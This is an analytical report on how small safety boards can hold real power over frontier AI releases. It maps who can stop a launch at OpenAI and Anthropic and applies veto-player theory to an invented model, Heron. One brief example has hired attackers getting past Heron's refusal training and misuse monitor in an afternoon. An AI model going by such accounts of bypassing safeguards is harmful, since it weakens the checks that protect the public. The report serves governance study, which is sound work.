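# Designing small safety boards with real power over frontier model releases

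## What a release board is and what it decides

A release board is a small group of people, inside an AI company or above its management, who review or approve the release of new frontier models. These are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the best-known ones are built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that finds security flaws for people who repair them can also find flaws for attackers, and a company has its best chance of addressing that risk before release. Without a release board, the chief executive normally decides whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. A board brings other people into that decision, in some companies only to advise and in others with the power to refuse.

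### What counts as a release

Release happens in steps, and the first takes place out of public view, when a company makes a model available only to its own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect companies to use their strongest models internally first, and perhaps never to sell some of them, because those models could do the work of AI researchers, who are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers.

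The next stage after internal use is limited access, in which the company lets in selected customers or partners. Under general access, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to it). In both cases the model stays on computers that the company controls, so the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. In an open-weights release, the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it.

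Each step needs its own precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with sealed-off test environments, internal deployment with close monitoring of the model's behaviour, and external deployment with protection against large-scale misuse. A board that first hears of a model just before external deployment has missed the first two steps.

### How a safety framework works

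A release board mostly reviews material from its company's safety framework, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability that triggers stricter requirements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly detailed example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended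 real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards for Critical models.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes some judgement. OpenAI sets warning scores in advance, but its reviewers also consider how sound the tests were and anything else they know. They treat the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

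### One model from test results to launch

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron and wants to start selling it to the public in five weeks. Heron and its numbers are invented, but the example follows the procedure OpenAI published in 2025.

The testers use a version of Heron that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company decided beforehand that 50 successes on a set of 80 hacking tasks would be a warning sign, and Heron completes 62. That result goes into a Capabilities Report for a group of senior staff, who can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study. They ask for the study, and outside specialists spend two weeks with Heron. The group then concludes that Heron can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which makes the model High.

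A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how somebody might do severe harm with Heron, what would stop them, how well each protection worked in tests, and how much risk remains. The engineers have trained Heron to refuse dangerous requests and have built a monitor to catch people who get round the refusals. A hired team of attackers gets past both in an afternoon. The group could still recommend launch, call for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. It chooses the last option and proposes selling Heron to vetted security firms now, and to everybody else once the monitor catches the attacks it missed. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive, who makes the decision.

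Besides approving or rejecting a launch, a board can give conditional approval, which allows the launch only once stated safeguards or limits on access are in place.

Something close to this happened in 2026 with OpenAI's model Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability and was pausing work and slowing the model down. By September 1 the company had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Days later the company opened a version to some organisations for defensive use only, with more advanced functions to follow in stages through a programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Between the first warning and the launch, OpenAI was also rewriting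 its safety framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A board set up to apply a company's thresholds should expect the company to revise them, possibly while a model is under review.

### Three kinds of body

Suppose a body of five people has read the Safeguards Report and voted four to one to release Heron only to vetted firms. A rival is launching the same week, and the chief executive wants Heron on general sale on Tuesday. Whether that happens depends on what kind of body it is.

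If the board is an advisory group of staff, Heron goes on general sale. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is this kind of board. It reviews the reports and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". An advisory vote still has some effect, because OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who goes against the group therefore does so on the record.

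An executive committee makes the decision itself. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives oversight of all frontier model operations to a board of four: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. The paper scores the company at 90% for having a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, but that score does not measure whether the committee could turn down its own chief executive. If such a committee votes against putting Heron on general sale on Tuesday, Heron stays off sale only if the chief executive accepts the vote. Executives normally report to the chief executive, who can overrule or replace them, so they may not vote against a release in the first place.

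If a committee of directors holds an approval right, the release can't go ahead without its consent. If the committee refuses, Heron goes only to the vetted firms. The chief executive can come back with a better monitor, argue the case, or try to get the committee changed. This arrangement is strong because directors have legal authority over the chief executive, but it is weakened by the fact that many of them work part-time and depend on management for information.

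A board committee can oversee safety without having the right to approve releases. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for, among other things, an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a committee that oversees the safety work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The duties it describes do not include approving releases. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed only to "aim" for a first committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the accord calls for, because it can halt a release.

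Written rules about risk do not remove the difference between these bodies, because somebody still has to decide whether the risk is too high. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds enough protection. For the details of who decides, the framework refers to the 2025 procedure, in which the chief executive accepts or declines the remaining risk.

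### The test of real power

In this report, a body has real power over releases if it can stop a release that the chief executive wants and still be in place for the next one.

An advisory group fails on the first half. The second half matters because a body can sometimes win once and not survive it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety, so this was not a dispute over a release. But it shows that a formal power may be worth little if the people who hold it lose their positions by using it. When OpenAI published the first version of its framework,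 the commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed the directors' explicit right to reverse a decision because it gave them an option other than firing the chief executive.

Resignation has the same problem. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, resigned in 2022 after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Their resignations made their protest public and effectively ended the board.

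The test leaves out whether a refusal was wise. A board could pass it and still be a poor judge of models.

### Why these boards are small

Release boards are small partly because companies now release models often, and a handful of people can meet at short notice and agree sooner than twenty can. A small board also reduces the risk of leaks, since members read about unreleased capabilities and about safeguards that do not yet work. Expertise is probably the hardest constraint. Few people can judge a test of bioweapons capability, fewer of them have no stake in the company, and most of those already have jobs.

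A small board can take fewer cases than a large one, examines each less deeply, and brings a narrower range of experience to risks that nobody has faced before. Conflicts of interest also matter more, because one member with a financial stake holds a fifth of the vote on a board of five, compared with a twentieth on a board of twenty. If a five-person board votes three to two against a launch, the chief executive has to win over only one member to reverse the decision.

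### Where the literature starts

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) gave the first systematic treatment of these choices for frontier companies in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They defined an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, which is broader than a release board. They asked what the board should be responsible for, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those decisions should bind the company, and what resources it needs.

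"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities for a board: overseeing model releases, advising the directors, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting the company's ethical principles and hearing whistleblowers. It considers release decisions among the most important points to intervene. A board could oversee individual releases or set a general strategy. For example, the company might offer models through an API instead of publishing the weights, or release a smaller model first and larger ones only if no serious misuse followed.

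They wrote that a board outside the company can bind it by contract, though the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under that contract. They thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, for a board inside the company to make legally binding decisions, and they pointed out that management or the directors could disband it at will. At the time, the only ethics board that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which had 22 members and rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. They expected many companies to resist giving a board that much power. They also warned that an extra layer of review can backfire if other teams rely on it and check less carefully themselves.

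Schuett and colleagues treated directors mainly as people an ethics board would advise, so their options largely leave out a committee of directors with its own approval right. They also wrote before companies had published safety frameworks with thresholds for a board to apply. Stix and colleagues extended the idea to models used only inside a company, proposing an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board alongside a technical team. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes furthest. It describes a single national project to build highly capable AI, whose board would have legal authority from an act of Congress to permit or forbid high-stakes steps. The board would decide by simple majority if a step is reversible and by a larger majority if it may not be. Any worried member of staff could trigger a first, short halt. No existing company has a board with this kind of authority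 from a legislature, but a board could match the required majority to how reversible a step is without it.

None of this work measures how release boards perform. Few exist, and AI companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The evidence on design therefore has to come largely from elsewhere, mostly from three bodies of research.

Veto-player theory, from political science, describes how far things can change when several people must all agree. If we know what everyone wants, we can use it to show that a board's consent would make no difference, but we can't use it to find out what the directors of a particular company want. Experiments on small groups can isolate causes, such as the effect of who speaks first or of facts that only one member holds. But the participants are often students or strangers working for an hour on a problem with a known answer, with no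 career or share price at stake. Studies of corporate boards involve real directors and real money, but companies choose their own directors, so a board that looks effective may simply belong to a well-run company. These studies also mostly track profits, share prices and accounting failures, which are common enough to count, unlike the disasters a release board is meant to prevent.

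## Finding out who can stop a release today

Anyone setting up or judging a release board first has to know who can already stop a release. OpenAI spreads the answer across a safety framework, an agreement with a state attorney general, and a board resolution that it had not published a year after passing it. Anthropic gives part of the answer in its safety policy and part in the prospectus for its sale of shares in November 2026. These documents come from different years, and the companies can change some of them far more easily than others.

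### How to map the decision chain

The method is to trace one planned release up through the company, recording a name and a document at each step.

1. Choose one model and one kind of release. The people who let staff use a model may not be the people who put it on general sale, and a map that mixes the two will probably be wrong about both.
2. Find out who proposes the release. Whoever does so usually picks the date and the safeguards, and everyone later in the chain responds to that package.
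3. List everyone whose consent the release needs, and read the verbs closely. A body that must approve can refuse. A body that reviews, advises, oversees or receives briefings can't, unless some other text gives it that power. Look out for sentences with no actor in them, too. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for internal use, and leaves out who approves it.
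4. Find out who can override the decision, in both directions. Somebody may be able to stop a release that others have approved, and somebody may be able to go ahead after others have refused.
5. For each person or body on the list, find out who appoints them, who can remove them and how long they serve. Then ask the same about the appointers. Stop when you reach people whom nobody in the company can remove, or when you find yourself back where you started.
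6. Record the document behind each entry, with its date, who can change it and who can enforce it.

A signed contract or a company's charter normally counts for more than a policy that the chief executive can rewrite. A newer text may also have replaced an older one that nobody corrected. Blog posts are weak evidence of a legal power, but they show how the company understood that power at the time. If the public documents don't answer a question, the right entry is "not stated", because outsiders who guess tend to assume the process is tidier than it is.

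It also helps to check whether the people in the documents still hold the jobs described there. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company's May 2026 framework lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, so anyone working out who can stop a release at OpenAI would want to know who holds that post now.

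The last step is to test the finished map with a hypothetical refusal. Suppose one body on it says no on Monday to a launch planned for Tuesday. The map should show who has to receive that answer and act on it, and what happens if they ignore it.

### OpenAI's staff and chief executive

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes the lower half of the company's decision chain. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a launch and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The appendix does not specify who proposes a launch.

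The rules on appointments strengthen the chief executive's position further. Under Appendix B, the group's members and chair are chosen by "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Members serve for one year, so the chief executive can replace a critic when the term ends. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Under that wording, the chair could overrule four worried members, and the recommendation would still be presented as the group's own.

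The group makes one decision by itself, which is whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. It only advises on the framework's contents, reviewing proposed changes and sending a recommendation through the same process as any other. The chief executive, who chooses the group's members and decides whether to accept their advice, therefore also makes the final decision, at this level, on the rules they apply.

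Appendix B also lets the board's Safety and Security Committee see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. If these were the only rules, the committee could not do either itself.

Other rules also apply, because OpenAI restructured six months later. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The foundation and the corporation each have their own board, and Appendix B, which predates the change, does not make clear which board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI's May 2026 framework still relies on Appendix B. In it, OpenAI gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for the purposes of European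 law, but does not state whether they can hold back a release in Europe. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August may soon replace the appendix.

### The memorandum with California

The strongest public text on who can stop an OpenAI release is a memorandum of understanding between the company and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, 2025. The attorney general had a say in what happened to the nonprofit because the office supervises charities in California. In the memorandum, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on commitments from OpenAI. The commitments that matter most for releases are in paragraphs 8 to 11.

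Paragraph 8 requires that, on safety and security issues, the corporation's directors consider only the mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

This duty is unusual because directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the shareholders' money against the public purpose, and a director who blocks a profitable launch might worry about having struck the wrong balance. OpenAI's directors don't have to strike that balance on safety questions. But the duty doesn't determine how a director should vote, since someone who favours a launch can argue entirely in terms of the mission that the public will benefit from the model. The duty also applies only once somebody has classified the question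 as one of safety. And the paragraph is addressed to directors, while under Appendix B the chief executive makes the first decision to launch, acting as an executive.

Paragraph 9 places the committee in the nonprofit, not the corporation. A committee of one organisation has no automatic authority over another, so the nonprofit and the corporation must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, but the memorandum does not require the company to publish them.

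The power this gives the committee depends on which of two plausible meanings "effective" has. Suppose the chief executive goes against the Safety Advisory Group and decides to put Heron, the invented model, on general sale on Tuesday, and the committee has not met. If the contract requires the committee's consent in advance, Heron stays off sale until the committee approves the release. If the contract only lets the committee step in, Heron goes on sale on Tuesday unless the committee meets first and blocks it.

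The word "approval" favours the first reading. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also describes the nonprofit as holding approval rights over safety and security decisions. Its signatories, who include a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, had campaigned against the company's original plan and had no reason to describe the result favourably.

The rest of the sentence in paragraph 9 supports the second reading, because it calls the right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives some idea of that practice. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the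 safety results for o1, a model it was launching at the time, but did not say that o1 had needed the committee's approval. Appendix B, from 2025, likewise describes the directors reviewing and reversing decisions that the chief executive has already made.

The September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority might settle the matter, but the memorandum quotes only one phrase from it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the whole resolution. Until outsiders can read it, or the contract, the cautious assumption is that the committee can stop a release if it acts, but that OpenAI may not have to wait for the committee before releasing a model.

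OpenAI's 2026 announcements give little information about who can stop a release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August statement about Astra, does not identify the people who judged that the model might be Critical. The safety overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, but does not name anyone who can lift the block.

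Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the corporation's. The chair may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus any other information the board gets on safety and security. This is a good safeguard against directors withholding information from the chair, but a weaker one against management withholding it from the directors, since the chair's entitlement is tied to what the board receives.

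Paragraph 11 gives the committee its clearest power. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. If the chief executive replies that Heron is below the threshold, or that its safeguards passed every test, the committee can still halt the release. It can also approve a release with conditions.

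The paragraph mentions halting a *release*, but the committee may not be able to stop OpenAI's own staff from using a model. Paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of development as well as deployment, which suggests that it could at least ask for safeguards. A new board's founding document should cover internal use explicitly.

### Who stands behind OpenAI's committee

The memorandum is harder to change than a company policy because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained similar commitments, could also intervene under charity law if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Either way, enforcement depends on a public official learning about the problem in time and being willing to take the case.

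The committee's authority is a little less secure than the memorandum as a whole. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to that authority. For some other changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, it must give at least 21 days' written notice with all the material facts. Paragraph 11 sets no such minimum for changes to the committee's authority, and the memorandum doesn't expressly require the attorney general's agreement to either kind of change. A change that took away the committee's power to halt releases would still contradict the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it, and the attorney general could presumably go to court over that.

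Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, but the paragraph doesn't call this power "sole" because the corporation's charter lets shareholders remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote, as long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They can't use this vote to remove anyone from the safety committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. They could still remove a committee member from the corporation's board if that member sits on it, which the chair does not.

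The chief executive answers to the corporation's board, which answers to the nonprofit's board. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for one person, so the corporation's board answered mostly to its own members. The memorandum does not set out who chooses the nonprofit's directors or how many committee members it takes to halt a release.

### Anthropic's ordinary procedure

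Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, states more directly who decides. The company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

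They approve the report first, and only then share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees whose job is to protect the company's mission. The policy requires them to share it "promptly" but sets no deadline. If Heron were an Anthropic model, the directors and trustees could first learn of the decision after the launch had begun.

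The officer has a stronger role on paper than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer's listed duties include approving the relevant development and deployment decisions, so a launch seems to need the officer's agreement as well as the chief executive's. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. It also does not say who appoints the officer or who can remove them, and the officer is a weak check if the chief executive can replace them at will. Anyone assessing Anthropic should ask about appointment and removal first, because ordinarily no one besides these two has to consent to a release.

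### When Anthropic's directors and trustees must approve

The board and the Trust do hold an approval right in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat.

This makes sense as a guard against a tempting excuse, since every company in a race can point to the others. But it makes the need for consent depend on which argument the company uses, not on how dangerous the model is. If the chief executive and the officer believe that Heron's monitor is good enough to make Heron safe, they don't need the marginal-risk argument. They therefore don't need consent from the directors or the trustees, even if most of those people would think the monitor useless. The policy does not name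 anyone to decide whether the argument has played a "major" role. Unless somebody else makes that judgement, it will fall to the chief executive and the officer, who need consent only if they decide the role was major.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The rule requiring approval from the board and the Trust refers only to the Risk Report, and the policy leaves open whether the separate analysis would need the same approval.

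The policy also lets the Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in April 2026. They could embarrass management, but they may come too late to affect a launch. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it would like reviewers to finish before the directors and trustees consider the report, and that it may require this later.

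Who decides at Anthropic matters more than it used to, because the company's policy now contains fewer automatic stops. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its own highly capable model. In most other cases, somebody has to weigh the risks and decide.

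The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This gives the directors more control over policy changes than they have under OpenAI's Appendix B. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so any map of the company's decision chain needs a date.

Enforcement is mostly internal. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents, which a full map would also have to include. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. Staff can report breaches anonymously. If the company finds a report is justified and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, so the directors have at least one source of information besides the chief executive's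 account.

### Whether the prospectus settles the matter

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports from its prospectus that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

According to the same article, the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, says in the article that he has not seen "any explicit mandate" that the decision should go to the board.

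Frazier's remark fits the safety policy, which contains no such mandate in the ordinary case. But the policy does give the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. That isn't apparent from the prospectus, and the policy is much easier to amend than the prospectus. Shareholders and trustees who care about who has the final say should probably want it set out in a more permanent document.

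The Trust has real power over directors, but using it takes time. Four directors are a majority of seven, so the Trust's appointees can outvote the rest if they agree, and a majority can normally instruct or dismiss a chief executive. To stop Heron this way, the trustees would have to learn of the launch, persuade their four directors or replace them, and wait for the board to meet and vote, which could take weeks. The founders can't elect a majority of the board, which protects the Trust's position, but they have enough votes to stop outside shareholders from electing a more cautious director.

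Anthropic's directors also work under a looser duty than OpenAI's. Stokel-Walker explains that Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' interests, those of the people its work affects, and its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore consider lost revenue when voting on a dangerous model, which paragraph 8 forbids OpenAI's directors from doing.

At Anthropic, a launch seems to need the approval of an officer below board level, and the board and Trust have a formal say only when the company relies on the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI's group below board level only advises, but a committee of its directors can halt any release. Judging by the texts alone, OpenAI's committee is the stronger check, because its members don't work for the chief executive and can halt a release without finding a breach of the rules.

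The table has two rows for Anthropic because its two procedures require consent from different people. It does not cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, but those companies may still name a decision-maker. Their current safety frameworks are a good place to start looking.

| Company and case | Who proposes the release? | Whose consent does it need? | Who can override? | Who appoints and removes these people? | Where is this written, and who can change it? |
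|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated in Appendix B | The chief executive or a delegate. Possibly also the Safety and Security Committee, depending on the unpublished terms of its approval right | The committee can require safeguards or halt the release. "The Board" can reverse a decision, but the text predates the split into two boards | The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group. The nonprofit's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them; shareholders can also remove some. Not stated for the nonprofit's own directors | Preparedness Framework, Appendix B (2025), which the chief executive can change. Memorandum with California (2025), which neither side can end alone |
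| Anthropic, ordinary case | Not stated; internal experts draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy gives nobody a direct override. A majority of directors could normally instruct the chief executive | The Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Not stated for the officer | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (2026), which the board can change on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer. Prospectus (2026) for the directors |
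| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated; internal experts draft the Risk Report | The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust | Not stated | As in the ordinary case. The founders helped to select the first trustees | The same policy, section 3.4 |

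## Working out whether the board's consent changes the outcome

A map of the decision chain shows whose consent a release needs, but not whether requiring it changes the outcome. If the board would approve every launch the chief executive would have proposed without a board, the requirement adds an approval step, but the company still releases the same models on the same terms.

Governments have a similar problem, because a new law may need the agreement of two chambers, a president and several coalition parties. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) gave a general method for working out how much such requirements constrain a government. The paper and the tests described below all concern governments, so applying the method to company boards is an extension.

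### Veto players and what they will accept

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players for new laws. Tsebelis counts a chamber only if it can block a law. Britain and Austria each have two chambers, but he counts only the lower one because it can eventually overrule the upper. By the same rule, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not a veto player.

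A veto that others can override may also have very little effect. *Veto Games*, a paper that models vetoes over a legislature, shows that a veto is the same as no veto if a simple majority can override it. Even a veto that only a unanimous legislature can override is weaker than an absolute one. A safety committee is in the weakest position if the full board can reverse its refusal by a simple majority and most directors already favour the launch.

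The next step is to establish the fallback, which is what happens if the veto players don't agree. Tsebelis usually calls this the status quo, but points out that "default solution" is more accurate, since a failure to agree doesn't always leave things as they were. For a release board, the fallback might be to keep the model unreleased or to release it on schedule.

The winset is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the fallback. Heron, the invented model from earlier, can show how to find it. Put the possible decisions on a scale from 0, an unrestricted release, to 10, no release:

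- At 2, Heron goes on general sale with the monitor it has now.
- At 4, it goes on general sale with its most dangerous hacking functions switched off.
- At 6, only vetted security firms can buy it.
- At 8, a few partners try it under supervision.

Assume that everyone has a favourite point and likes other points less the further away they are. The chief executive's favourite is 2, and the fallback, no release, is 10. A board member whose favourite is 6 is four steps from the fallback, so that member finds anything within four steps of 6, from 2 to 10, at least as good as no release. A member whose favourite is 8 is two steps from the fallback and accepts only 6 to 10. In general, a member whose favourite is *b* accepts anything from 2*b* − 10 to 10, or the whole scale if 2*b* − 10 is below zero.

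The chief executive's favourite point is eight steps from the fallback, so the chief executive would accept any point on the scale. The winset, meaning the points that both the chief executive and the board accept, runs from 2 to 10 if the board's favourite is 6, and from 6 to 10 if it is 8. These ranges count a tie with the fallback as acceptance.

When a board has several members, its favourite is that of the member whose vote decides the result. Suppose five members have favourites of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. If a release needs three votes, the member at 6 decides, because the members at 3 and 5 will accept anything that member accepts. If it needs four, the member at 8 decides. Tsebelis calls a body like this a collective veto player, and his *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) shows that the winset shrinks as the required majority rises. Below, "a board at 6" means a board whose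 deciding member has a favourite of 6.

### Why another veto player may add nothing

Adding a veto player can shrink the winset, the set of outcomes that all veto players accept, but can never enlarge it, because the first three players also accept anything that all four accept. This holds however many issues are at stake. But it assumes that everyone's preferences are fixed, so it doesn't address Schuett and colleagues' worry that other teams will check less carefully.

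Adding a veto player may also leave the winset unchanged. Suppose the chief executive is at 2 and the board at 6, so the winset runs from 2 to 10. The company then gives a veto to a second body, whose favourite is 4. That body accepts the whole scale, so the winset stays the same. Tsebelis describes such a body as absorbed by the other two. If the second body's favourite is 8 instead, it refuses everything below 6, and the winset shrinks to the range from 6 to 10.

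Absorption doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Someone prefers a proposal to the fallback if their favourite lies on the proposal's side of the halfway point between the two. If the chief executive's favourite, 2, and the board's, 6, are both on that side, so is every point between them. Anyone with a favourite from 2 to 6 will therefore accept any proposal those two accept, whatever the fallback.

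The stretch from 2 to 6 is called the unanimity core, and it contains the outcomes that the chief executive and the board would never both agree to leave. From 5, for example, any move towards 2 makes the board worse off, and any move towards 6 makes the chief executive worse off. From 10, both would gain by moving to 6. If the fallback lies in the core, the two will never both agree to replace it. Suppose the company's rule were that Heron goes on sale on schedule, at 2, unless the chief executive and the board both agree to something else. The chief executive would already have the best possible outcome and would refuse any change, so the board's power to withhold consent would have no effect.

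When the fallback is no release, the winset depends only on the most cautious veto player. A new body at 1 would be outside the core, and so not absorbed in Tsebelis's sense, but it would still accept everything the board accepts. The number of consents is therefore a poor guide to how well a company restrains itself. When Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, four parties must consent. If the trustees are the most cautious of the four, the other three consents add no restraint on this scale, and neither would a fifth from a body of moderates.

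In France, the president has to sign government ordinances. Tsebelis argues that this makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. His power to refuse had begun to matter because he and the majority wanted different things, but the majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

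### What the proposer gets

The winset shows which outcomes could pass, but there are often many, and which one happens depends largely on who makes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal analysed this for local public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In many American towns, officials propose a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the law sets the fallback, which might be last year's budget or no money at all.

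Romer and Rosenthal assume that the officials want to spend as much as possible. The agenda setter, their term for whoever controls the proposal, proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters find no worse than the fallback, even if most of them would prefer a smaller one. So the worse the fallback, the more the agenda setter gets. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. Voters approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is in worse condition, though under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the replacement would be the same either way.

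In the Heron example, the chief executive is the agenda setter. Suppose the chief executive makes a single proposal, the board can only accept or reject it, and rejection means no release. A board at 6 would prefer to release Heron only to vetted security firms, but it accepts anything from 2 upwards. The chief executive therefore proposes 2, and the board agrees. Heron goes on general sale with its present monitor, as it would have without the board.

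A board at 8 accepts nothing below 6, so the chief executive has to offer 6, and Heron goes only to the vetted firms. This board's veto has changed the outcome a good deal. But the board wanted a small supervised trial, and it considers selling to the vetted firms no better than not releasing Heron at all, so the chief executive gets all the benefit of the agreement.

Now suppose the board can set the conditions, and the chief executive can only accept them or not launch. The board then gets the conditions it prefers, whether 6 or 8, because the chief executive prefers either to no release.

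| Board's favourite | What it accepts rather than no release | Outcome if the chief executive makes the only proposal | Outcome if the board sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
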